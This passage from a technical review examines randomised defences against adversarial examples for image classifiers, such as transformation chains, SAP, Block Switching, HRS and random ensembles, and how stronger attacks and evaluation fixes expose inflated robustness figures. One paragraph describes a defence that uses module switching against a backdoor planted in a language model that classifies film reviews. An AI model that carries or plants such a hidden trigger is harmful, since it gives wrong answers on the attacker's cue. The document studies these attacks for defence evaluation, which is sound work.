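
### How noise slows the attack

An attacker with exact gradients still faces the randomness of the draws. To study this randomness separately, Sitawarin and colleagues built a defence from differentiable transformations only, replacing operations such as rounding with smooth versions. To make the defence as strong as they could, they started from 33 transformations and tuned the strength of each one, or the probability of applying it, with Bayesian optimisation, an automatic search that proposes new settings based on earlier results. The final version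 for Imagenette has 18 transformations, including flips, blurs, edge filters and several kinds of noise. It draws 14 of them in random order for each of 20 copies of the image, then averages the predicted probabilities.

An attacker who averages n draws gets an estimate ĝ of the true gradient. Let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of this estimate, meaning its expected squared distance from the true gradient. For a smooth and convex problem, the remaining error after T steps is at most of the order of

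1/T + σ/√T

The first term shrinks quickly. The second comes from the noise and shrinks slowly, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Averaging n draws per step also helps, but it only divides the variance by n, so the second term depends on the product n · T. Doubling the draws per step therefore reduces this term no more than doubling the number of steps. To do better with the same amount of computation, an attacker needs a less noisy gradient from each draw. The formula assumes a convex problem, and attacks on image classifiers are not convex, so it is only a guide here.

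Gradients are very noisy in this defence. Sitawarin and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient's signs, since PGD uses only those. The variance was 0.97, close to the value of 1 it would have if +1 and −1 were equally likely. For a typical pixel value, a single draw therefore gives the more common sign less than 60% of the time.

Fixing the order of transformations within each step reduced the noise. Standard EOT draws a new order for each of the ten copies in a step. If the attacker uses the same order for all ten and varies only the other settings, the variance falls to 0.94. The estimate is then biased because it is based on only one order, but the next step uses another. This change alone lowered the defence's accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.

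### The stronger attack, part by part

The new attack keeps the shared order and makes three further changes, the first of which is to the loss. Standard EOT averages the cross-entropy loss over the draws. Cross-entropy depends on the softmax function, which turns the network's raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities. When the network is confident, this function is nearly flat. If the logits of two classes differ by g in favour of the correct one, the gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵍ), which is 0.27 for g = 1 and 0.0025 for g = 6. A draw on which the network is nearly fooled therefore counts about a hundred times as much as one on which it is confident, and one or two draws may dominate an average over ten.

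Sitawarin and colleagues average the logits first and then use a linear loss:

L = max over j ≠ y of Fⱼ − F_y, where F = (1/n) · Σ f(tᵢ(x))

Here y is the true class, and F_y is its average logit over the n transformed copies. The attack raises the average logit of the strongest wrong class and lowers that of the true class. Every copy has the same weight, however confident the network is, and all the copies push towards the same wrong class. The gradients of this loss varied less than those of the two versions of cross-entropy it was compared with.

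The second change comes from research on transfer. A randomised defence is effectively a huge ensemble of models, and the attacker has gradients for only a few of them, so the perturbation must transfer to the rest. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes EOT as a transfer attack, because the attacker optimises against an average while the deployed system draws new random values.

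Sitawarin and colleagues tried four methods for improving transfer, and only one helped in every setting. It relies on the structure of residual networks such as ResNet, in which each block adds a correction g(z) to its input z, and a skip connection carries z forward unchanged. The gradient through a block is 1 + g′(z), which the attacker replaces with 1 + 0.5 · g′(z) in the backward pass. This cuts the weight of a route through five corrections to 1/32 of its former value but leaves the route along the skip connections at full weight. The skip route carries simple features of the image, which seem to differ less between draws, and the measured variance fell again.

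The table gives the accuracy of the tuned defence on Imagenette without the third change.

| Attack with 10 draws per step | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% |
| Linear loss on averaged logits | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| The same, with emphasis on skip connections | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% |

At 50 steps, the attacks look almost equally weak. Standard EOT then levels off at an accuracy that could easily be mistaken for the defence's true robustness. More draws per step didn't help it. With 200 steps, accuracy was 74.8% for five draws and 76.1% for twenty. With the linear loss, the same increase in draws lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5%.

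Momentum is the third change, and it had the largest effect. The attacker keeps a running total v of past gradients and moves along that:

v ← μ · v + ĝ

The constant μ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly old gradients fade. With μ = 0.9 the total covers roughly the last ten steps, and with μ = 0.99 the last hundred. Random errors from different steps tend to cancel, while any direction the steps share builds up. This lets the attacker average over many more draws without computing extra gradients. The drawback is that the old gradients were computed on slightly different versions of the image.

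The best value of μ varied between settings. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore used aggregated momentum (AggMo), which keeps several running totals, each with a different value of μ, and moves along their average. They used six totals, but any number from four up worked about equally well.

The attack with all three changes lowered accuracy from 89.0% on clean images to 6.3%, compared with 70.8% under standard EOT. Aggregated momentum without the new loss lowered accuracy to 23%, but more slowly, and the other two changes without momentum lowered it to about 51%. Under the full attack, accuracy took more than a thousand steps to level off.

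These percentages are averages over ten fresh evaluations of each finished image, and every prediction combines 20 random copies, so a lucky draw does not explain the attack's success. For most images, a single perturbation remained effective through chains of 14 random transformations, such as flips, blurs and noise, but the standard attack had failed to find it.

### Why AutoAttack missed it

AutoAttack, the suite behind the RobustBench figures, did even worse than standard EOT when Sitawarin and colleagues ran its standard version with ten draws per gradient. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, had described it as suitable for randomised defences too, because it found lower robust accuracy than had been reported for the randomised models tested.

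| Attack on the tuned defence | Imagenette, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

AutoAttack also has a mode meant for randomised models. On Imagenette it left 88.6%, practically the same as no attack.

This is partly because AutoAttack usually stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it. Stopping early saves time on a deterministic model, but a randomised model may have made that first error by chance. Suppose an image fools the classifier on only 2% of draws. Over 100 checks the attacker has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error, and may then stop with an image that the classifier nearly always gets right. Early stopping explains only some of the gap, because accuracy on Imagenette was still 77.3% when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an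 image as misclassified if it had fooled the model at any point during AutoAttack.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) traced the same problem to particular lines of AutoAttack's code. Its proposed fix evaluates each candidate image 20 times and keeps the one with the lowest accuracy. Against three defences that clean the input with an image-generating model, the fix lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6 to 11 points under a limit on the change to each pixel, to about the level PGD with EOT had already reached.

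A single evaluation can also make a defence look too weak, if the evaluator counts a lucky error as a success and never tests the image again. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) re-tested saved images from an earlier attack on this kind of defence on repeated random draws, and found substantially higher robust accuracy than the attack had reported. Evaluators can avoid both problems by finishing the attack, saving the images and testing each one on many new draws.

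Habibi and colleagues still relied on AutoAttack's random mode in 2026 for their oscillator network's 76.63% accuracy. They also ran PGD with 100 steps, five restarts and five draws per gradient, which gave 76.10%, so plain PGD was slightly stronger than the suite. Accuracy kept falling as they added steps. They took this as a sign that the gradients were informative, but it also means a longer attack might lower accuracy further. Their network may have much less noisy gradients than a chain of 14 transformations, but an attack with momentum and a thousand or more steps would be a better test.

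### Where the chains did help

The tuned defence did much better on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, it kept 29.9% accuracy under the new attack, while an ordinary network fell to 0%. The new attack lowered accuracy by only four points more than standard EOT did. Sitawarin and colleagues then combined the defence with adversarial training, using their attack to produce the training examples.

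| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues' method) | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

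On CIFAR-10, the combination came within four points of ordinary adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was no better. On Imagenette, adversarial training hardly helped. Sitawarin and colleagues blame the attack used in training, whose 50 steps were too few to find strong examples against such a noisy defence. Training with a thousand steps would have required too much computation. Randomness can therefore also hinder the defender by making it harder to find adversarial examples to train on.

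They also tested each family of transformations on its own on Imagenette. Under a 200-step attack, accuracy was 8.4% with added noise, 3.6% with lossy compression and 0.8% with geometric changes. It fell to 0% with blurs, colour changes, edge filters and stylisation. On CIFAR-10, longer chains generally increased robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

The exact-gradient attack requires differentiable transformations, and only some of the original BaRT's are differentiable. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked the original mixture on CIFAR-10, also using momentum and averaged gradients. Accuracy under attack was 3.4% with one transformation, 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. The last figure may partly reflect real robustness, but it may also be inflated by some of the gradient error that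 inflated BaRT's results on larger images.

### Making the gradients disagree

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) ran the newest test of BaRT on ImageNet in *DRIFT*, which proposes a competing defence. They attacked BaRT on four networks with BPDA and EOT, using perturbations limited to only 4/255. With five transformations, BaRT kept 5% to 11% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 0% to 9% under AutoAttack.

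The DRIFT paper argues that BaRT fails because its transformations leave the gradients too well aligned, and that adding more transformations does not solve this. DRIFT puts a small set of trained filters, four in the main experiments, in front of an already trained network and chooses among them at random. Training keeps the filters accurate on clean images but penalises them when their gradients point in similar directions, measured by squared cosine similarity. Under PGD with EOT, the four defended networks kept 48% to 57% accuracy, compared with less than 10% for the same design without the penalties.

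The theory behind DRIFT supports it less than it seems to. Its main theorem limits how well a perturbation made for one filter transfers to the others, but an EOT attacker makes the perturbation for all of them at once. This can work even when the filters' gradients are orthogonal. Suppose four filters have orthogonal gradients of equal length. A step along their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with each, so to a first approximation it raises the loss on every filter by half as much as a step of the same length made for that filter alone. With N such gradients, the increase is smaller by a factor of √N, so orthogonality helps a defence with thousands of truly different draws far more than one with four.

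Guesmi and Shafique checked that DRIFT's gradients neither vanish nor explode and match measured changes in the loss. These checks are evidence against some forms of gradient masking, but they don't show that the adaptive attacks, which had 40 steps, ran long enough. Sitawarin and colleagues' defence still had 80% accuracy after 50 steps of an attack with the improved loss, but accuracy fell to 6.3% when the attacker added momentum and ran more steps.

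## Networks that switch blocks at random

Random resizing, BaRT and DRIFT all randomly transform the image before it reaches the network. A defender can also randomise the network itself, so that the same image passes through different weights on each run. The best-known schemes store several versions of part of the network and pick one at random for each input. Their designers wanted to improve on stochastic activation pruning (SAP), an earlier defence that randomly switches off single neurons. The way SAP failed explains much of what they changed.

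### Switching off neurons at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated attack and defence as a zero-sum game. The best strategy in such a game is often a random one, so they made a trained network behave randomly, without retraining it. Take a layer whose m neurons output the values h₁ to hₘ, called activations. On each run, SAP does the following:

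1. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its size, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σ|hₖ|.
2. Draw r activations with these probabilities, putting each one back after drawing it. The recommended r is m, the width of the layer.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

Larger activations are more likely to survive, which limits the loss of accuracy. Step 4 divides each surviving activation hⱼ by its probability of surviving, qⱼ, so its average value over many runs is still hⱼ. If all the activations in a wide layer were equal, SAP would drop about 37% of them on each run.

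On CIFAR-10, SAP lowered clean accuracy from 89.8% to 83.3%. At a perturbation budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, an attack with many small steps reduced the plain network's accuracy to 31.0%. The same attack, averaging ten gradients per step, reduced the SAP network's accuracy to 76.7%. But adversarial images that Dhillon and colleagues made on the plain network reduced the SAP network's accuracy to 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defence therefore did much better than one who took it into account, which is a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the result to the noise and computation involved in attacking SAP directly.

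They also tried ordinary dropout, which drops each neuron with the same probability, and several kinds of Gaussian noise on the weights and activations. None of these matched SAP, and they left the reason as an open question.

### The attack that had to be repeated

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP in 2018 with EOT, averaging ten gradients per step, and reported 0% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They correctly concluded that SAP gives no real protection, but their experiment was faulty. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), one from each team, explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that SAP averages the network's output over many runs, while Carlini's re-implementation used a single run. To bring clean accuracy back to about 83%, Carlini had doubled the number of draws r, which made the pruning much milder. In the example with equal activations,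 doubling r lowers the share of dropped neurons from 37% to 14%.

The 2018 attack mostly failed against a correct version of SAP. It reached its target class on fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps, while images made on the network without SAP reached it 70% of the time. Dhillon and Carlini therefore tried BPDA, running each image forward through SAP but computing the gradient as if SAP had dropped nothing. This reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

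Dhillon and Carlini warn that BPDA often weakens an attack because it uses an incorrect gradient, as with BaRT's trained substitutes. It probably works against SAP because SAP keeps every activation correct on average. Each random version of the network is a perturbed copy of the plain one, so the plain network's noise-free gradient suits most of them.

### One block in several versions

Block Switching removes this shortcut because it has no plain network from which all the random versions derive. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Block Switching*, build the defended network as follows:

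1. Train several networks of the same design, each from different random starting weights. The main experiment uses five.
2. Cut each network in two. Keep the lower part, with all the convolutional layers and the first dense layer, and throw the upper part away.
3. Place the lower parts side by side as channels and connect them to one new upper part with random weights.
4. Train the result again on the same images while the active channel keeps changing, so that the upper part learns to work with all of them.
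5. At prediction time, pick one channel at random for each input.

The second round of training took five passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. A prediction needs no more computation than in an ordinary network, because only one channel runs, but the defender has to store five lower parts. Clean accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 78.3% for the ordinary network.

Wang and colleagues used targeted attacks and counted an attack as successful if the network gave the attacker's chosen label. The table shows the success rates on CIFAR-10.

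| Attack | Ordinary network | SAP | Block Switching, 5 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | 25.0% | 24.8% | 8.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 93.3% | 22.2% |

With nine channels, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded only 12.1% of the time, and clean accuracy was still 78.2%.

This comparison used a mild version of SAP. Wang and colleagues pruned activations at a single place near the end of the network, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.03 points, whereas Dhillon and colleagues had pruned throughout the network and lowered it by 6.5 points. The milder version unsurprisingly did little against the Carlini–Wagner attack.

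To explain the advantage of Block Switching, Wang and colleagues sampled the gradient 100 times for the same image. The values for a given pixel clustered around one peak with SAP but formed several separate peaks with Block Switching, presumably because each channel has its own gradient. They argue that widely spread gradients make an attack harder, and that in the extreme case following them is no better than a random walk.

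### One channel in five

The success rates are close to one divided by the number of channels. With five channels, that would be 20%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack reached 22.2% on CIFAR-10 and 21.0% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With nine channels, it would be 11.1%, and the attack reached 12.1%. One would expect these rates if a typical adversarial image fooled only the channel that was active when the attack settled on it.

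The attack itself could produce this pattern. Each step uses only one channel, and, as in the tests of random resizing, Carlini–Wagner tends to stop at images just past the boundary between two classes. Raising its confidence margin, κ, pushes them further, but Wang and colleagues do not report its value.

Wang and colleagues correctly defined the attacker's goal as the highest average success over the random channels, but they did not optimise for it in their attacks, because they never averaged the gradients. With five channels, an attacker can compute the average exactly from five gradients, one for each channel. For the attacker, the randomised classifier then becomes an ordinary deterministic function that takes five times as long to differentiate. Their attack used up to ten rounds of 100 steps, so an exact version would need up to 5,000 gradients per image instead of 1,000, which is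 still little compute for a network with four convolutional layers.

The 22.2% figure therefore shows that an image made for one channel seldom fools the others, but it gives little evidence about whether an image made for all five would fool them.

### Several switches in a row

A second paper by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, divides the network into several blocks and stores several versions of each, called channels. Hierarchical random switching (HRS) selects one channel at random for each block, and the selected channels form a path with the same structure as the original network. The number of possible paths is the product of the numbers of channels in each block. The largest model in the main experiments has two blocks of 30 channels, so 60 stored channels give 30 × 30 = 900 paths.

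Every lower channel has to work with every upper one. Training all 900 paths separately would be expensive and would not produce interchangeable parts, so Wang and colleagues train from the bottom up:

1. Train 30 complete networks from different random weights. Keep their lower parts as the channels of the first block, and freeze them.
2. Train an upper channel from random weights on top of the first block while that block keeps switching, so that the new channel adapts to all 30 lower ones.
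3. Repeat this for each of the 30 upper channels. With more than two blocks, freeze the second and go on to the third.

The number of training runs is the sum of the channel counts, 60, rather than their product, 900. The 900-path network had 78.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.48 points less than the undefended network.

Wang and colleagues compared HRS with SAP, dropout at prediction time and Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer. At a budget of 8/255, PGD produced its target class on 51.1% of images against HRS and on 100% against each of the other defences. CW-PGD, a variant that uses the Carlini–Wagner loss, succeeded on 54.5% against HRS and 100% against the others. Adversarial training stopped attacks about as often as HRS but lowered clean accuracy by about seven points.

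Unlike the Block Switching paper, the HRS paper includes two attacks designed for randomness. One is EOT with ten draws per step, and the other makes the adversarial image on a single fixed path or, for the other defences, on the network with its randomness turned off. Against HRS, EOT did only slightly better than the standard attack, and the fixed-path attack did worse. Against SAP, dropout and noise, turning the randomness off worked about as well as EOT, which is consistent with these defences producing perturbed copies of one underlying network. Wang and colleagues conclude that gradient masking does not explain the results and that HRS is robust because its randomness is decentralised, meaning that no single path represents the others.

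They also measured the standard deviation of the gradient across draws, which was 0.03 for SAP, 0.64 for Gaussian noise and 0.80 for HRS with 900 paths. The share of PGD attacks that failed, averaged over several attack strengths, rose in the same order, from 29% to 40% to 70%. This correlation does not show why the attacks failed, because highly variable gradients would make a weak attack fail even if good adversarial images existed, as happened with the tuned chain of 14 transformations.

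### A score for the trade-off

HRS costs so little accuracy that Wang and colleagues proposed a measure to bring this out, the defence efficiency score. It divides what a defence gains against attacks by what it loses on clean images:

score = (increase in the share of failed attacks) / (loss of clean accuracy + 0.002)

The small constant prevents division by zero or by a slightly negative loss. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, HRS scored 35.4 on average over models of different sizes, compared with 7.4 for adversarial training, 6.2 for Gaussian noise and 0.8 for dropout. On MNIST under CW-PGD, however, Gaussian noise scored higher than HRS, with 82.8 against 74.9.

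When the accuracy loss is small, the score is very sensitive to changes in it. With 900 paths, HRS stopped 48.9% of PGD attacks and lost 0.48 points of accuracy, which gives a score of about 72 if the undefended network stops none. But the measured accuracy of this model has a deviation of about 0.23 points, and changing the loss by that amount would move the score to 54 or 109. A defence that stopped only 2% of attacks without losing any accuracy would score 10, higher than adversarial training. Wang and colleagues avoid such cases by comparing defences that stop a similar percentage of attacks.

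A more basic weakness is that the score's numerator depends on the attack. If masked gradients make an attack fail, the score rises just as it would for real robustness. Most random defences reduce accuracy only slightly, so a weak attack can easily make them look far more efficient than adversarial training.

### Shared weaknesses

The argument for HRS starts with an experiment in which networks with the same design but different starting weights had adversarial examples in different places. Wang and colleagues infer that an attacker must find a weakness shared by all the variants, which is "strictly more difficult" than fooling one. A shared weakness can't be easier to find, but separate attacks on separate networks would end in different places even if one existed, because nothing steers them towards it.

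The appendix to the HRS paper has better evidence, from models with one, two and three switching blocks of five channels each. The table gives the success rate of CW-PGD against these models on CIFAR-10.

| Blocks | Paths | Clean accuracy | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 78.8% | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 78.7% | 35.6% | 81.2% |
| 3 | 125 | 74.9% | 33.7% | 65.9% |

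The first model picks one of its five channels at random, so an attack that fooled only one channel per image would succeed at most 20% of the time. At 8/255 the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time, so the average image must have fooled more than four channels. These perturbations are larger than those in the Block Switching paper, with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74 compared with 0.69. But at 4/255, where they are only slightly longer at most (0.87), the success rate was still more than twice the earlier 22.2%. Channels trained from different starting weights evidently share many weaknesses. Going from 5 paths to 25 reduced success at 8/255 by only four points. Adding the third block helped more but lowered clean accuracy by almost four points.

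Tests on ensembles also show that different starting weights alone give little protection. In *Ensemble-in-One*, Cai, Ning and colleagues quote results for ordinary ensembles, whose members are trained independently and vote by averaging their predictions. A white-box attack limited to perturbations of at most 0.01 (about 2.5/255) left 1.5% accuracy with three members, 2.1% with five and 3.2% with eight. These figures do not carry over directly to a network that picks one path, because fooling an average is easier than fooling every member.

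### A step larger than the permitted region

The attack's settings may explain much of the 51.1% for HRS. The paper's appendix gives a PGD step size of 0.1, with 100 steps, while the budget of 8/255 is about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang's (2019) guide to the published code, *Hierarchical Random Switching*, lists the same step size and number of steps as defaults, so the 0.1 does not look like a misprint.

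Suppose the program applies both numbers to pixel values between 0 and 1. The change to a pixel value then always lies between −0.031 and +0.031, a range 0.062 wide. A step of 0.1 is wider than the whole range. Even from the lowest point, a step upwards leads to −0.031 + 0.1 = 0.069, and the projection clips this back to +0.031. After every step, therefore,

change to the pixel value = ε · sign(latest gradient)

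wherever the pixel value was before, apart from clipping at black and white. Each step throws away the perturbation built up so far and jumps to a corner of the permitted region. Earlier steps matter only because they determine where the attacker measures the next gradient.

This does limited harm on a network whose gradients agree from one draw to the next, but it could be serious against HRS. Suppose increasing a pixel value would help the attacker on 60% of the paths and hurt on 40%. With steps of 0.1, the pixel ends at the wrong limit 40% of the time, because only the last path drawn matters. With steps of 2/255, as in the attack by Mądry and colleagues, the moves partly average out over the draws. The pixel then ends on the wrong side of its original value only about 11% of the time, if the proportions stay the same throughout the attack.

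The same settings would hardly have protected SAP, dropout or Gaussian noise, because the random versions of each network have similar gradients. The last gradient is then nearly as useful to the attacker as an average of several, and a single large step can succeed. The difference between 51.1% for HRS and 100% for the others could therefore partly reflect how much an oversized step weakens the attack on each defence. This is an inference from the published settings, and it is wrong if the program rescales the step before using it.

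EOT does not remove the problem. Averaging ten draws helps the attack choose a better corner at each step, but ten is a small sample of 900 paths, and the attack still starts afresh at every step. Wang and colleagues chose ten because they found no significant benefit from more in a pilot study. If the pilot used the same step size, that result may reflect the limits of that attack rather than those of averaging.

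Every attack on HRS also aimed at one chosen wrong class. Athalye and colleagues point out that attacks that accept any error are harder to defend against. An attack that misses its target class may still cause a wrong label, so the 48.9% failure rate of attacks on HRS is not a robust accuracy and can't be compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured for adversarial training at the same budget.

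### A test that would settle the matter

A better attack on HRS would use small steps, many iterations and an untargeted loss, and it would average over all 900 paths. The last part sounds expensive but isn't, because the paths share their parts. Let lᵢ be the i-th lower channel, uⱼ the j-th upper channel and Jᵢ the matrix of derivatives of lᵢ. By the chain rule, the sum of the 900 gradients is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∇ₓ L( uⱼ(lᵢ(x)), y ) = Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ · [ Σⱼ ∇ₕ L( uⱼ(h), y ) at h = lᵢ(x) ]

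For each lower channel, the attacker adds up the gradients from the 30 upper channels and sends the sum back through the lower channel once. This takes 30 backward passes through the lower part, which contains all the convolutional layers, instead of 900. In the default version of the code, the upper part is just two small dense layers, which add little computation. An exact gradient for HRS therefore takes about 30 times as much computation as a gradient for the undefended network.

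The evaluator could then run each finished image through all 900 paths and report the exact share it fools. If most images fooled most paths, HRS would have failed in the same way as random resizing. If no image fooled more than about half of the paths, even after thousands of steps, HRS would offer something the other defences here do not.

No outside group appears to have published such a test. In 2019 Wang invited others to try further attacks and offered trained models, and in 2021 he shared two for CIFAR-10. The papers that cite HRS mostly mention it in passing. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) discusses it further but does not attack it. In adversarial reprogramming, an attacker learns an altered input format that gives them free use of a network for a different task, such as reading digits with a classifier built for CIFAR-10. In tests by Wang and colleagues,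 reprogramming reached up to 95% accuracy on digits with an undefended network, and much less with HRS. The 2022 paper describes HRS as the only earlier defence against this threat, but criticises its designers for testing only white-box attackers, which it calls unrealistic.

An attack has reduced SAP to 0.1% accuracy. The published results for HRS are probably also too favourable, but nobody has measured by how much.

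### Later switching networks

Later designs look for parts that take fewer resources to switch. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) proposes hardware that runs one adversarially trained network at a randomly chosen numerical precision, rounding the network's numbers to more or fewer bits. The argument for the defence is that adversarial images made at one precision often fail at another. Like the fixed-path attack on HRS, this is evidence about transfer between versions, and an attacker who knows the available precisions can average over all of them.

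*An integrated Auto Encoder-Block Switching defense approach to prevent adversarial attacks* (2022) builds directly on Block Switching. Its defence first passes the image through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, to try to remove the perturbation. The switching block serves as a backup. Because an autoencoder is also a neural network, a white-box attacker can normally compute gradients through both parts together.

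In *Random Normalization Aggregation for Adversarial Defense*, Dong, Chen and colleagues switch only the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers. Some types of normalisation use averages stored during training, while others compute them from the current image. Dong and colleagues noticed that adversarial images made on a network with one type work less well against a network with another. On CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy was usually around 70% against images made on a network with a different type, and around 50% against images made on the network itself. They therefore keep several types at each layer and pick one at random each time the network runs. With n types and L layers there are nᴸ possible paths, so two types in 20 layers give more than a million.

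Dong and colleagues also change the adversarial training by making each adversarial image on one random path and training another path on it, so that the paths become resistant to each other's adversarial examples. Clean accuracy was 2.45 points higher, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 8.53 points higher, than with the same training on a ResNet-18 without the random layers.

In their setting, the attacker makes the image on one random path and the defender classifies it on another. They stress that the two paths will almost never match, since the chance is one in nᴸ. But, as with random resizing, the attacker only needs a perturbation that works on most paths. All the paths also share the same convolutional weights, so they may well be more alike than the separately trained channels of HRS. A gain of 8.53 points against a 20-step attack is promising, but the tuned random chain still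 looked strong after 200 steps of standard EOT.

Cai and colleagues use many paths during training but drop the random choice at prediction time. Their network is much like HRS, with several copies of every convolutional layer. Two copies of each of 19 layers in a ResNet-20 give 2¹⁹ = 524,288 paths. During training, they alter an image slightly until one path's internal signals resemble those for a different image, and then train other paths to classify the altered image correctly. This teaches each path to resist alterations that fool other paths. The defender then picks one path, discards the rest and deploys an ordinary deterministic network. Cai and colleagues avoid randomness at prediction time because it takes more computing resources and attackers can partly get round it with EOT.

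*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) makes a similar change to a defence by Dong and Xu that replaces some convolutional filters with new random ones for every prediction. The modified version draws a few sets of random filters before training, trains one model for each set and takes a vote of their predictions. An attacker can differentiate this vote directly, so the result of an evaluation no longer depends on how well the attacker averages over random draws.

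Random switching has also been used against backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model during training, so that any input containing it gets the attacker's chosen answer. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) combines modules from several models to break up the backdoor, following a plan found by a randomly seeded search. In one test on a language model that classifies film reviews, the attacker knew one such plan and trained the backdoor into exactly the modules it would keep. The defender ran the search with other seeds, and the resulting plans still weakened the backdoor. The defender makes the random choice once, before deployment, and this attacker had to plant the backdoor without knowing what that choice would be.

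## Drawing one classifier from an ensemble

A randomised ensemble, also called a mixture, stores a few complete networks and draws one of them, with fixed probabilities, to answer each query. Random switching is much easier to analyse in this form. Like Block Switching, a randomised ensemble needs no more computation per prediction than a single network, whereas an ordinary ensemble runs all its members and combines their outputs.

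With two or five members, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly. Noisy gradients therefore can't protect the ensemble, and the only question left is whether one perturbation can fool several members at once. If member i answers with probability αᵢ, the accuracy on an attacked input x is

min over δ within the budget of Σ αᵢ · 1[ member i is right about x + δ ]

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The robust accuracies of mixtures in this section are averages over the draw in this sense. Given the attacked images, evaluators can calculate them exactly because they know every αᵢ.

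### The game-theoretic argument

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, treat binary classification as a zero-sum game. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker chooses a perturbation for every input. The attacker gains the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, minus a penalty. The penalty is λ, a number between 0 and 1, times either the share of inputs changed or the average size of the changes. It represents limits such as computing resources or the risk of detection.

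In their first theorem, they prove that if neither side randomises, this game has no equilibrium, meaning no classifier and attack that are each the best reply to the other. Suppose a classifier separates cats from trucks. Because the attacker is penalised for changing inputs, it moves only the cats near the boundary, just far enough to cross it. The strip they came from now contains only the few trucks that were already there. The defender's best reply is to label that strip "truck", but this moves the boundary, so the old attack is no longer the best one.

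This alone doesn't rule out a best fixed classifier for a defender who has to commit first. But according to the second theorem, any fixed classifier h₁ has a strictly higher risk than some mixture of h₁ and h₂, where h₂ is the best reply to the optimal attack on h₁. In a drawing by Pinot and colleagues, an attacker can fool an ordinary classifier on eight points. Adversarial training blocks five of these attacks but allows four new ones, leaving seven. With an equal mixture, two of the old attacks always succeed, and six old and three new ones succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5.

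The theorem depends on how the attacker is penalised. When the penalty is λ for each changed input, the theorem requires the weight w of the second classifier to be below both λ and 1 − λ. An attack that fools only h₂ then raises the chance of an error by w, which is less than the penalty, so the attacker has no reason to make it. The weight that the theorem allows shrinks to zero as λ does. PGD has no such penalty, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything against it.

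Pinot and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT). They adversarially train one network, generate adversarial examples against it, and train a second network normally on those examples. In the main experiment, 80% of queries go to the first network and 20% to the second. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. Both attacks used 100 steps and the exact average over the two networks.

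| Classifier | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, length up to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 83% | 42% | 35% |
| BAT mixture | 80% | 55% | 53% |

The 55% is doubtful because an attacker could ignore the second network and run PGD on the first. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained network in the table, it would then be right on about 42% of images. Even if the second network were always right, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 100% = 53.6%, so the adaptive attack was weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

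### Two classifiers worked out in full

A small example shows how an attack can use the exact average and still fail. Take an input from the positive class and two linear classifiers, each of which looks at a different feature. Both give the input a score of 0.8, and any positive score is a correct answer. If the attacker moves the input a distance a towards the first classifier's boundary and b towards the second's, the scores become

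f₁ = 0.8 − a and f₂ = 0.8 − b, with a² + b² ≤ 1

The last condition is a Euclidean budget of 1. Moving the input by 1 along the first axis fools the first classifier but uses the whole budget, so the second still classifies the input correctly. To fool both, a and b must each exceed 0.8, which requires a perturbation longer than √(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.13 and so exceeds the budget. An attacker can therefore fool either classifier but not both, and drawing one at random with equal probability raises robust accuracy on this input from 0% for either classifier alone to 50%.

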